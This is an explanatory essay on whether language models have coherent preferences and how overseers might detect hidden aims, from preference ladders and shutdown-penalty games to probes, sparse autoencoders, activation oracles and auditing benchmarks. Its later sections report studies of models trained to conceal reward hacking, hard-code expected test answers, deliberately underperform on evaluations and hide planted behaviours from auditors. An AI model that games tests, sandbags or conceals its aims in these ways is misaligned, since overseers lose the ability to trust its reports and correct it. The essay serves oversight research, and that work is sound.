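In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) repeat an objection from philosophy that representations of this kind are easy to construct. A utility function can represent any choices among a fixed list of outcomes, whatever produced them, as long as the choices cover every pair and contain no cycle. Suppose a model always picks the description that comes first in alphabetical order. Its choices would never form a cycle, and a fitted utility function would predict them almost perfectly, including those not used to fit it. Yet the model wouldn't care about the outcomes described, just as the man with the two files didn't care about the candidates.

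The alphabetical model would fail the test with the presidential candidates, because the alphabetical position of "A Democrat wins" is not an average of the candidates' positions. The objection therefore applies less to the evidence on lotteries than to the low rate of cycles and the good fit.

Imitation could explain more of the results than alphabetical order could. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) describes experiments with two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas. People had chosen 28 Tenits over 26 Tanas, which doesn't show whether they liked Tenits better, since there were more of them. When language models later chose between a safe option and a risky one, they took the safe option much more often if it paid in the currency the people had chosen. In its explanations, ChatGPT-4o always treated the human choice as a preference for that currency. The tendency weakened as following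 it became more costly, but it was nearly as strong as in an earlier experiment where people really did prefer one currency. A model that gives the answers it thinks people would give could express a very orderly set of preferences that reflects only what it thinks other people prefer.

The other objection is that the answers may not come from a single source. On one view, which Ajayi and colleagues trace to Murray Shanahan and colleagues, a language model has learned from its training text to produce many possible characters, and has no stable identity behind them. Suppose a model answers each question as one of three characters, chosen at random. They rank what to do with the contents of a room as follows:

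| Character | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Store | Give away | Throw away |
| 2 | Give away | Throw away | Store |
| 3 | Throw away | Store | Give away |

Over many questions, the model will prefer storing to giving away, giving away to throwing away, and throwing away to storing, each two thirds of the time. The overseer sees a cycle, although each character's preferences are consistent.

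The low rate of cycles in large models counts against a mixture like this one. However, it is compatible with several characters who agree about the outcomes on the list, or with one character who answers whenever the question takes this form. In the second case, the fitted ranking would be that character's real ranking, but an overseer couldn't rely on it in a conversation where a different character answered.

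### Raising one property in seven steps

A ranking is more useful if it extends to outcomes that weren't on the list. If a model prefers outcome A to outcome B, it should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. Ajayi and colleagues tested this with outcome descriptions that Mazeika and colleagues had used. For each description, they found one property that made the outcome better or worse by degrees. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 then wrote three weaker and three stronger versions, giving a "ladder" of seven. In an invented example, a ladder about storing someone's belongings might run from a leaking shed to a dry, locked archive.

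A badly written ladder could make a consistent model look inconsistent. People therefore revised 35 of the ladders, and another model, GPT-5.5, checked whether each step was a clear improvement on the one below. Of 146 ladders, 100 passed. Each version then faced the same 30 comparison statements, 20 times each, with the order of the options swapped half the time. For each ladder and comparison statement, this gives seven win rates, p₁ to p₇. The set passes if the rate never falls as the outcome improves:

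p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇.

The table shows how many of the 3,000 sets passed for models that the researchers tested both with and without a chance to reason before answering.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

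Size did not predict the score within the GPT-5.4 family, where the middle model did best both with and without reasoning. All three models did better with reasoning, and the smallest model with reasoning did better than the largest without it. But GLM-4.5 did worse with reasoning, so the benefit may not be general.

Misunderstanding the ladders is unlikely to explain the failures. When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one about 97% of the time on average, and GPT-5.4 did so 99% of the time. A model's preferences can therefore form a cycle in which it prefers A to B, an improved A to the original A, and B to the improved A.

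But the score is very strict. If a model picks one outcome 10 times out of 20 and the next one on the ladder 9 times, the whole set fails. The average score over all 16 configurations was 59.5%. If the six steps in each set were independent, only about 8% of them would have to go the wrong way to produce that figure. Ajayi and colleagues report other measures that look better for the models. The best-fitting curve that never falls accounted for 93% of the variation in win rates on average, and knowing an outcome's place on its ladder clearly helped to predict choices the researchers had held back.

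The score can also overstate a model's consistency, because win rates that stay flat across a ladder still pass. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, but its win rates barely rose from the bottom of the ladders to the top, and it had the smallest proportion of sets with a statistically clear trend, at 58%. Some of its apparent consistency may come from responding little to the differences between steps.

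These results conflict less than they seem to with a cycle rate below 1%. Triples drawn from 500 varied outcomes mostly contain large differences, whereas a ladder consists of near neighbours. A model might reliably rank a parrot against a war and still make mistakes between one kind of parrot and a slightly better one. The near neighbours matter most for an overseer with coarse categories, because they are the fine states that a category lumps together.

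One result fits the idea that a model has many characters until training settles on one. A version of GLM-4.5 trained only to predict text, without the later training that makes a model behave as an assistant, passed the test on just 10.1% of the sets. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers scored this version by the probabilities it gave to each answer, and a probability can dip slightly where a count of 20 choices would stay level. Its curves were close to rising ones.

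### Whether the rankings affect what models do

A model gains or loses nothing by choosing between two descriptions. Several studies have instead looked for preferences that a model would act on, work for or give something up to satisfy.

In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) had models play a short game. A model picks 1, 2 or 3 and earns that many points, with the stated goal of earning as many as possible. Picking 3 also brings a penalty, such as shutdown, deletion or less computing power, with an intensity from 0 to 10. In another version, picking 2 brings a reward of free time. A model that dislikes shutdown but also wants points should pick 3 when the penalty is mild and switch to a lower number when it is severe. If the log-odds of picking 3 are β₀ + β₁ × intensity, the model switches at an intensity of −β₀/β₁, which is 6 when β₀ is 3 and β₁ is −0.5.

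The researchers ran each intensity 50 times for every combination of model and penalty or reward. Of 48 combinations, 23 showed a statistically significant effect of intensity and 15 had a switching point within the range. According to the abstract, only five (10.4%) met the researchers' standard for coherent preferences, but the introduction gives 8.3%, which would be four. The researchers found no trade-off in 26 combinations.

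A model that always picks 3 could lack any preference about shutdown. It could also be following the instruction to maximise points, or it might not believe that a number game will get it shut down. The penalties are also vague. Nobody explains what a shutdown with an intensity of 7 would involve, so the model has to supply the details. Earlier experiments by Geoff Keeling and colleagues, which Mikaelson and colleagues extended, had a similar problem with penalties described as pain. Some models treated "extremely mild" pain as severe, possibly because of the word "extremely".

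Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model will work harder for an outcome it prefers. They first repeated the usual forced choices with seven models and four kinds of outcome, such as saving the lives of people of different nationalities. The fitted values predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and never less than 88.9%. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. This outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in half of the cases and from the bottom third in the other half. Three other language models judged the entries in pairs without seeing the promised outcomes.

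| Change in the prompt | How often the judges preferred the entry with the change | Clear improvements, out of 28 combinations of model and task |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred outcome instead of a dispreferred one | 51.2% | 0 |
| An appeal to make a strong effort | 76.8% | 25 |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 |
| A harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% | not applicable |

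The appeals to effort succeeded, so the models weren't already doing their best, and the judges could tell good work from bad. The harmful outcomes also show that a promised consequence can affect a model's work. But almost any model would have learned from its training to object to those outcomes, and promised consequences had no such effect where a model's individual ranking should have made the difference.

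The study is strong evidence against treating a fitted ranking as goals that a model will pursue in everything it does, though the ranking could still guide other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman report that Katarina Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences affected their advice about donations and what they refused to do, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Advising someone where to donate is much closer to choosing between outcomes than writing a better essay is.

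In the most direct test so far, *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models pairs of tasks and required each model to pick one and start doing it. One experiment offered a shorter and a longer version of the same job. The models chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious, such as converting temperatures, than when it was creative, such as inventing crossword clues. This held even when both kinds of work required the same amount of text, so a simple preference for writing less would not explain the difference. The difference was larger in more capable models.

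In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. They avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. The researchers had also constructed questions from what models write when told to write anything they like, and the models strongly preferred these to almost every question people had really asked. Wang and colleagues call this a preference for leisure, but the models might only be picking the questions whose answers they were most likely to write anyway.

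More capable models again had fewer cycles. On the questions, the correlation between capability and the rate of cycles was −0.67, or −0.60 without the models that tended to pick whichever option came first or second. On a set of professional tasks, the correlation without such models was only −0.25, which could easily be chance. So the trend that Mazeika and colleagues found also appears in choices with consequences, though on the professional tasks it may reflect little more than weak models favouring a position.

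Wang and colleagues think that developers did not intend many of these preferences, since companies are unlikely to want assistants that dislike tedious work. They sorted the tasks into categories such as "real estate", which the models tended to avoid, but they acknowledge that the models could have been reacting to something else those tasks had in common. The choices would then reveal a stable preference that the researchers had mislabeled, as any overseer might.

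### When a vague description could produce a reversal

A one-sentence description of an outcome is a coarse category. Anyone who compares it with something else has to fill in the missing details, and may fill them in differently depending on the alternative. A model with a single fixed utility function could therefore produce preference cycles that look like proof that it has no such function.

Suppose a ladder about tidying includes the steps "a helper tidies the room" and "a helper tidies the room until every surface is bare". The model values ordinary tidying at 10 if the helper puts the things in a cupboard and at 2 if the helper throws them away. Bare surfaces add 1 in either case, giving 11 and 3. The comparison statement has a value of 7. When the second step appears next to the comparison statement, "until every surface is bare" suggests that the helper throws things away, and the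 model assumes the helper stores them in 20% of cases. When the two steps appear side by side, they seem to differ only in thoroughness, so the model assumes the helper stores the things in 80% of cases for both.

| Choice | Assumed share of storing | Values | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tidying or the comparison | 80% | 8.4 against 7 | Ordinary tidying |
| Thorough or ordinary tidying | 80% for both | 9.4 against 8.4 | Thorough tidying |
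| Thorough tidying or the comparison | 20% | 4.6 against 7 | The comparison |

The system therefore produces a cycle of the kind that Ajayi and colleagues count as a failure, even though it maximises expected utility every time. Their checks might not detect this, because GPT-5.5 judged the steps of each ladder side by side, and a reader comparing them that way would hold the other details constant.

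The published results don't show how common this is. Scores were lowest for outcomes about religion and personal freedom, at around 40%, and highest for those about life and species, at 68% without reasoning and 89% with it. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce real disagreements in their training text. But a sentence about religious freedom may also leave more details unspecified than one about saving a species. Reasoning could help a model weigh the same details consistently, or lead it to assume the same details each time.

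An experiment could separate the two explanations by specifying what happens to the things. Researchers would take a ladder on which a model reversed its choice and write two versions of each step, one in which the things go into a cupboard and one in which the helper throws them away. If changing shares caused the reversal, it should disappear. The model in the example would choose both stored versions (10 and 11) over the comparison statement (7), and reject both thrown-away versions (2 and 3). If it still chose ordinary tidying with storage over the comparison statement, but the comparison statement over thorough tidying with storage, doubts about storage could not explain the reversal.

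A second stage would state the probability of storage and vary it. Ordinary tidying is worth 7 when 10p + 2(1 − p) = 7, which gives p = 62.5%. Thorough tidying is worth 7 at 50%. A model that averages should switch its choice at those two probabilities. The researchers could also ask the model to continue each original description many times, separately for each pairing, and measure how often the things ended up in the cupboard. When the alternative is the comparison statement, that share should be above 62.5% for ordinary tidying and below 50% for thorough tidying. The continuations would be weaker evidence than the switching points, because what a model writes in them may differ from what influences its choice.

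Longer descriptions might make any model more or less consistent for reasons unrelated to shares, so some versions should include equally long details that don't matter, such as the colour of the door. If the reversals disappear when the shares are specified, the shares probably caused them. If the reversals remain, the result is less clear, because the model may be inconsistent or its preferences may depend on a detail that the descriptions didn't specify.

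Autenrieth's study gives a small example, with people instead of models, of how much a missing detail can matter. Teaching experts could not agree on how important it is for an AI system to give emotional support. In a later round, 17 experts saw two versions, one in which the system gives support itself and one in which it notices stress and refers the student to a person. One expert preferred the first, eight preferred the second, and eight thought both were important, depending on the context. Some of the apparent disagreement may have been about which kind of support the question referred to.

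### How finely to describe the outcomes

Any apparent inconsistency in preferences can also be explained away by supposing that the observer missed a detail. The philosopher John Broome discusses a man called Maurice, who would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering and would rather stay at home than visit Rome, yet chooses mountaineering over staying at home. These preferences appear to form a cycle, but Maurice explains that staying at home would be cowardly if he could have gone mountaineering, but not if the alternative was Rome. He has four outcomes in mind where the observer counted three, and his preferences among the four contain no cycle.

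An observer can remove any cycle in the same way, by treating "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C" as different outcomes. As with the tidying log, any set of choices then counts as consistent. The observer also can't predict a new choice, because its outcomes have never come up before.

Broome proposes distinguishing two outcomes only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice is a reasonable thing to care about, so Maurice is consistent. A model that favours whichever option is listed first is inconsistent, because an option's place in the list is not a reasonable thing to care about. Wang and colleagues agree that position shouldn't matter, and count the resulting cycles as incoherent whatever their cause. Mazeika and colleagues instead average over both orders, so a model that always picks the first option counts as indifferent.

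Broome's rule is harder to apply to a system that may draw distinctions people don't. An overseer can recognise cowardice as a reason but might dismiss an unfamiliar distinction as arbitrary only because it means nothing to people. If the household system cared whether storage was damp and the overseer had never heard of damp, they would reject the one description that makes sense of its choices.

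Interpretationism offers a different standard, under which a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024, *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*). The view does not require consciousness or intelligence, and very simple creatures could qualify. On this account, an overseer should prefer the description of outcomes that lets a few beliefs and desires explain the most behaviour.

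Suppose the overseer has records of the system tidying 20 houses. One explanation gives each house a separate outcome with its own value, so it needs 20 numbers and can't predict what the system will do in the next house. Another has two outcomes, "stored" and "thrown away", and needs two numbers plus a rule for predicting the share of items stored based on cupboard space. If the second explanation fits nearly as well, it is better, and it also predicts what the system will do in the next house. If half the houses turned out to be damp and the predictions failed there, it would be worth using another number to add "damp" as a third distinction. The overseer could do this without deciding whether damp is a reasonable thing to care about.

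This standard also lets critics and defenders of the fitted rankings argue about more than the fit. A utility function fits the alphabetical model's choices perfectly, but "it picks the first in alphabetical order" explains them in far fewer words than 500 separate values. For a real language model, the main rival explanation is probably a desire to be helpful. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, observes that if people produced the replies that language models do, we would assume they wanted to give cooperative responses, and asks whether the same is true of the models. That desire would explain much of what Zhou and Ackerman found. A cooperative writer tries harder when asked for more effort and is reluctant to help fund something harmful, but has no reason to write a better essay for one nationality than for another. A desire to be helpful would not explain the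 models' dislike of tedious tasks or of questions with unwelcome answers, since a cooperative writer would do the work.

If a model plays several characters, an interpretationist can attribute desires to each of them, provided its behaviour is coherent enough. The overseer would then have several rankings to recover and would also have to predict which character will act.

The drawback of this approach is that desires depend on which explanation is best, and two explanations can be equally good. Interpretationists usually break such ties by assuming that the system is broadly rational and has mostly true beliefs. This assumption favours the keeper over the discarder, whose beliefs about storage are always the wrong way round. But a developer who suspected that training had produced a discarder would want more than a rule about how to interpret behaviour.

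For the interpretationists Lederman and Mahowald describe, beliefs and desires are patterns in what a system does as a whole, and no particular internal state has to correspond to them. Other philosophers think behaviour is not the only thing that counts. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein look at both a model's dispositions to act and its internal representations. If they are right that both matter, two models that made the same choices in every test could still want different things, and an overseer would have to look inside them to find out.

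## Whether a system's internals reveal aims that its choices do not

The keeper and the discarder both have roomy houses tidied and leave cramped ones alone. But if they could choose the method, the keeper would store everything and the discarder would throw everything away, so something inside them must differ. An overseer who could find that difference could tell them apart before either had that choice.

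Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, recalls a debate among philosophers in the 1970s about how to work out a stranger's beliefs and desires. Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter could do this from behaviour alone, while David Lewis let the interpreter use every physical fact about the stranger. For people, Lewis's approach is only a thought experiment, because nobody knows that much about anyone's brain. Developers can record nearly every step of an AI system's computation, but Chalmers expects that turning such records into a list of beliefs and goals will take decades.

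### Whose categories the results come in

Each layer of a neural network produces its own representation, a list of numbers called activations. Methods for interpreting activations differ in where their categories come from.

A linear probe uses categories that the overseer already has. Researchers might collect activations from 500 rooms where the system knew that the things were in storage and 500 where it knew that they were in the bin. They then look for weights w and a constant b such that

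score = w · h + b

is high for one group and low for the other, where h is the list of activations. If the score also separates new cases, the activations carry information about the label. But a probe can find only the distinction in its labels.

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each list of activations from a few entries in a very large dictionary:

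h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ.

The d's are fixed directions, which researchers call features, and almost all of the a's are zero for any given input. Chalmers describes a sparse autoencoder that Anthropic trained on its model Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. It had 34 million features, of which only about 100 were active at a time. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model's output kept returning to the bridge.

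Since the training uses no human categories, a dictionary could contain distinctions the overseer lacks. Someone still has to work out what each feature represents from the inputs that activate it, and in this case Claude did much of that work. Just under half of the features seemed interpretable. The others may be noise, or they may include concepts with no human name, and we cannot determine which with this method.

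In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about a model's activations, with the answers in ordinary language. An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. The researchers add that model's activations to the oracle's own at a placeholder in the question, and train the oracle on about a million examples. Some examples are questions about hidden instructions, some are yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest require the oracle to give the words that came before or after the point where the activations were taken. An overseer can then ask about anything, or request an open-ended description, without first collecting labelled cases, but the answer still comes in words that people already use.

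An oracle is a reporter of the kind Christiano and colleagues discuss, so it may be accurate only on questions like those in its training. It is also hard to evaluate. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that. If the text says the helper put the photographs in the cupboard, such an oracle will correctly answer "stored" without finding anything a reader of the text would miss.

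### What would make an internal state a preference

Suppose a method finds that the concepts of photographs and the bin are active in the household system. The system might be representing that the photographs are in the bin, or that they are not. Even if we knew it was representing that they are in the bin, it could believe this, want it, or merely suppose it to work out what would follow. Chalmers distinguishes a concept from a proposition, and a proposition from an attitude towards it, such as belief or desire. Sparse autoencoders mostly find concepts. Probes can find propositions that a system seems to treat as true, but it is not obvious how to extend probes to goals.

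Most philosophical theories hold that what an internal state represents depends on what it correlates with (information), what it does to later processing and behaviour (use), or both. The classic principle for desires is about use. It holds that a system desires an outcome roughly when it acts in ways that would bring the outcome about if its beliefs were true. To show that a state is a desire, researchers therefore have to change the state and see whether the system's choices change to match. They often change it by "steering", which means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs.

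Steering alone can't separate values from beliefs. Suppose researchers steer the household system along a direction they associate with storing, and it starts having cramped houses tidied. The value of tidying there was 3.6 and must now be above 5, say 6. Steering may have raised the system's expected share of storing from 20% to 50%, since 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. Or it may have raised the value of storing from 10 to 22, since 0.2 × 22 + 0.8 × 2 is also 6.

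So the ambiguity that made the keeper and the discarder look alike can also arise in the system's internals. The researchers could help resolve it by offering the bet on storage while the steering was on. If the system became indifferent at 50% instead of 20%, they would have changed a belief, but if it was still indifferent at 20%, they would have changed a value.

### Directions that predict and change choices

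Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for preferences in the activations of two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. Each model chose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000. The researchers fitted a utility to each task, much as Mazeika and colleagues did for outcomes, and trained a linear probe to predict the utilities. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. On topics left out of training, the correlations fell only to 0.83 and 0.87.

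A probe could perform this well just by recognising types of task. To rule that out, the researchers kept the tasks the same and changed the model's preferences. The probe normally scored a harmful task 4.52 points lower than a harmless one on the same topic. When the prompt told Gemma to play an evil character, the probe scored the harmful task 1.15 points higher. The researchers also trained a probe on a separate model that only encodes text, and that probe's ranking did not reverse. In another test, they added instructions such as "you adore cheese", and the changes in the scores had a correlation of about 0.95 with the changes in Gemma's choices.

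They then steered Gemma by adding the probe's direction to one task in a pair and subtracting it from the other. The chance that Gemma chose the first task was about 1% at the strongest negative setting and 99% at the strongest positive one. A random direction of the same size had no effect. This is good evidence that the probe's direction is involved in Gemma's choices. But the same methods had no comparable effect on Qwen, even though the probe had predicted Qwen's choices better than Gemma's.

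A direction that is good for prediction can be bad for control, and *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains why mathematically. In an invented example with two units, unit 1 is more active when things are in storage but also in bright light, while unit 2 responds only to light. The best probe subtracts unit 2 from unit 1, which cancels the effect of the light. Steering along the probe's direction raises unit 1, as intended, but also lowers unit 2, as if the room had gone dark.

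*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found that when a model had conflicting instructions, for example about whether to answer in plain text, the direction that best separated the cases was not the best one for controlling the model. That direction reached only 0.156 on the study's measure of control, and it made the model refuse or repeat itself. An average of several probes reached 0.53.

Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that several directions unrelated to theirs also track the model's preferences. Their direction also separates true statements from false ones, so it may represent something broader than liking a task. Pushing along it steered Gemma's choices under every character they tried, but the effect on open-ended conversation depended on the character, and it seemed to make the evil one more evil. They found no clear sign of one set of preferences underlying all the characters,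 which suggests that an overseer would have to know which character was active before interpreting the score.

A utility probe could still help an overseer with coarse categories, because it scores each case separately. If the scores for "tidied" rooms fell into two clusters, the system would probably value two kinds of tidying differently, and the overseer could compare rooms from each cluster to find the difference. Gilg and colleagues scored tasks that the prompts described, so their results do not show whether a probe would pick up a distinction that the prompts left out.

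There is evidence that hidden states can affect choices without leaving any sign in the text. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) had models write twelve short passages about two meaningless places with names like "Zone K7". The models then processed the finished text again. During the passages about one zone, the researchers steered the models along a direction that separates passages about states such as contentment from passages about states such as dread. They switched the steering off before asking which zone the model would choose. The more positive the steering had been, the more the model favoured the zone it was applied to, although the visible text was identical in all conditions.

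Berg and Kaiser found a robust effect in five of the seven models they tested. Someone who saw only the transcript and the choice could not have explained it. But the researchers had planted the hidden state, so the experiment doesn't show how often such states affect ordinary choices. The effect was about as large when the passages described another person's visit. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the model stores the state as a property of the zone, not as a memory of its own feelings, which is roughly what one would expect of a value attached to an option. The effect was not robust in Gemma-3-27B, the model that Gilg and colleagues steered so successfully, so the two studies may not have found the same mechanism.

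### Searching for planted aims

The researchers in these experiments knew what they were looking for, but an overseer who suspects a hidden aim does not. Other researchers have therefore trained models to have a secret aim and asked someone else to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model they had trained to exploit flaws in its own reward system and to conceal this. Three teams found the objective. The teams had different access to the model, so the result can't be credited to any one method.

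Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on 20 models, each with a secret word that it would hint at but never say. The oracles named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used internals. On models that followed a secret instruction, they were right 59% of the time, compared with 52%. They often guessed wrong, and their answers did not show when they were unsure, because they had not been trained to express doubt.

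Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran the largest comparison of methods, *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They then trained the models further not to confess. The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most conditions it had one other tool. It investigated each model 16 times per tool, making ten guesses each time, and a run succeeded if any guess was right.

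| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many generated texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many generated chats in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many generated openings that the model's reply must start with | 51.6% |
| Results from another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools do not use internals. On the models easiest to audit, the tools that use internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the more effective training against confession, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. Steering towards honesty was the least successful because it made models admit to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed up on these false admissions.

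The investigator was responsible for some of these failures. One model wrote programs that contained the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming competitions. This was a strong clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A better investigator might do more with the same tools. In another case, the tools helped greatly. The investigator detected a model's bias against AI regulation in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with an activation oracle. But it succeeded in 15 with generated openings.

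The benchmark is a weak test of whether a model's internals reveal aims that its choices do not, because every planted behaviour shows in the model's choices under the right conditions. The researchers checked this before the audits began. An investigator therefore needs only the right prompt, which gives an advantage to tools that generate many prompts. Internals should matter more if a model can recognise a test and behave differently in it. Sheshadri and colleagues mention a 2025 experiment of this kind by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, in which prompting alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on evaluations.

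Aims planted by narrow training may be easier to find than natural ones, because such training changes a small and readable part of a model's activations. An aim that developed gradually throughout training might be much more spread out.

### What a model is ready to put into words

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This record has an advantage over a list of features because its sentences can express goals as well as concepts. But Chalmers cites experiments in which models gave false reasons for their answers, and he expects the written steps to leave out a great deal as well.

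In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a way to look for concepts that a model could put into words but hasn't. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the "Jacobian lens". For each word in the model's vocabulary, it finds the direction in a layer's activations that makes the model more likely to say that word, either immediately or later. It starts from the matrix

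J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h,

which measures how much a small change in the activations h of a middle layer changes those of the last layer. The average covers a thousand prompts, so that it reflects what an activation generally disposes the model to say and not what it happens to do in one conversation. Multiplying the current activations by J and applying the model's normal final step gives a ranked list of words.

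When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think about citrus fruit while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" came at the top of the list. The list included "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to please biased reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in another trained to write malicious code. In some safety tests, words such as "fake" appeared, and removing those representations could bring out harmful behaviour that the model had otherwise concealed. These words are signs of intentions that would not be visible in the output. But a single word doesn't show what attitude the model has towards it, since a model might represent "trick" because it plans one or because it has noticed one.

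The representations that the lens finds never account for more than 10% of the variance in the activations, but they seem to matter far more for what a model reports than that figure suggests. The researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then replaced its representation of that item with the representation of another. Replacing only the part that the lens finds put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced only the rest. When they suppressed the part that the lens finds, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning.

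In one experiment especially relevant to an overseer with coarse categories, the model read a passage that called for an adjective next. When asked to continue the passage, it supplied an adjective, but the word "adjective" did not appear in the lens. When the model was asked which part of speech came next, the word appeared while it was reading the same passage. The model used the distinction both times, but only the question brought it into a form the lens can detect.

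If the household system treats damp storage in this way, it could avoid damp cupboards without "damp" appearing in the lens until an overseer asked about it. The basic lens also covers only concepts that match a single entry in the model's vocabulary, though the researchers describe extensions to phrases.

### Distinctions that have no human name

Every successful search described here was for something that people had already put into words. Sheshadri and colleagues could describe each of their 14 behaviours in a sentence, and Berg and Kaiser built their direction from passages about eight named emotional states. These results provide little evidence about whether the same methods would find an aim that depends on a distinction nobody has named.

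Sparse autoencoders look like the best hope here because they propose features without labels, but an overseer has reason not to treat a dictionary as a list of the system's own fine states. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found that the dictionaries are incomplete. They also trained autoencoders on the features of other autoencoders, and found that a feature from a large dictionary often breaks down into several features from a smaller one. For example, a large dictionary might have a single feature for damp storage where a small one has separate features for "storage" and "damp". The number of kinds of storage the system appears to distinguish would then depend partly on the dictionary size the researchers chose.

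Leask and colleagues suggest choosing the dictionary size that suits the task. Someone looking for preferences could apply the interpretationists' standard and use a finer dictionary only if it predicts the system's choices better. This can work even if no level of detail is the true one, but only if at least one dictionary contains the distinction the system's preferences depend on.

An overseer could even use a feature without understanding it. The system described earlier values dry storage at 14, damp storage at −26 and throwing things away at 2. Suppose the overseer has never thought about damp, but notices that some feature is active in certain rooms where the things are stored. The overseer then counts those rooms separately and adds a third house.

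| House | Stored, feature inactive | Stored, feature active | Thrown away | Measured value of "tidied" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much cupboard space | 72% | 8% | 20% | 8.4 |
| Little cupboard space | 18% | 2% | 80% | 3.6 |
| Third house | 40% | 40% | 20% | −4.4 |

Each row gives an equation, and the only solution is 14, −26 and 2. The overseer now knows that the system strongly dislikes whatever activates the feature, and can inspect the rooms where it is active.

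This works only if the feature tracks a difference that the system takes into account, and if the system's expectations match the overseer's counts. With millions of features to try, some would also fit three houses by accident, so the overseer would need more houses to test the solution. But the method answers part of the objection about names, because the equations need a way to count cases, and an internal feature might provide one before anyone has a word for the difference.

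The overseer needs a word for a distinction the system makes in order to ask the system about it or mention it in feedback. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and machines have different concepts and should develop new words to share them. A good new word should be general enough to use in many contexts and specific enough to convey something precise. In their demonstrations, one new word controlled the length of a language model's answers and another made them more varied.

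Length and variety are human concepts that the researchers could have measured anyway. The demonstrations are therefore better evidence that people can teach machines new words than that people can learn new concepts from machines. The AlphaZero study is better evidence of such learning, since the grandmasters learned ideas that came from the machine. Chalmers allows for a harder case, in which a system's attitudes have contents that no sentence in its language or ours can express. He suggests that people may need new notation to describe these contents even imperfectly.

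People could also learn a slightly wrong meaning for a new word. If the overseer learned the word for the unknown feature from photographs of damp cupboards, they might think it meant "stained" and apply it to a dry cupboard with an old mark on the wall. They could check their understanding by predicting which cupboards in new houses would activate the feature.
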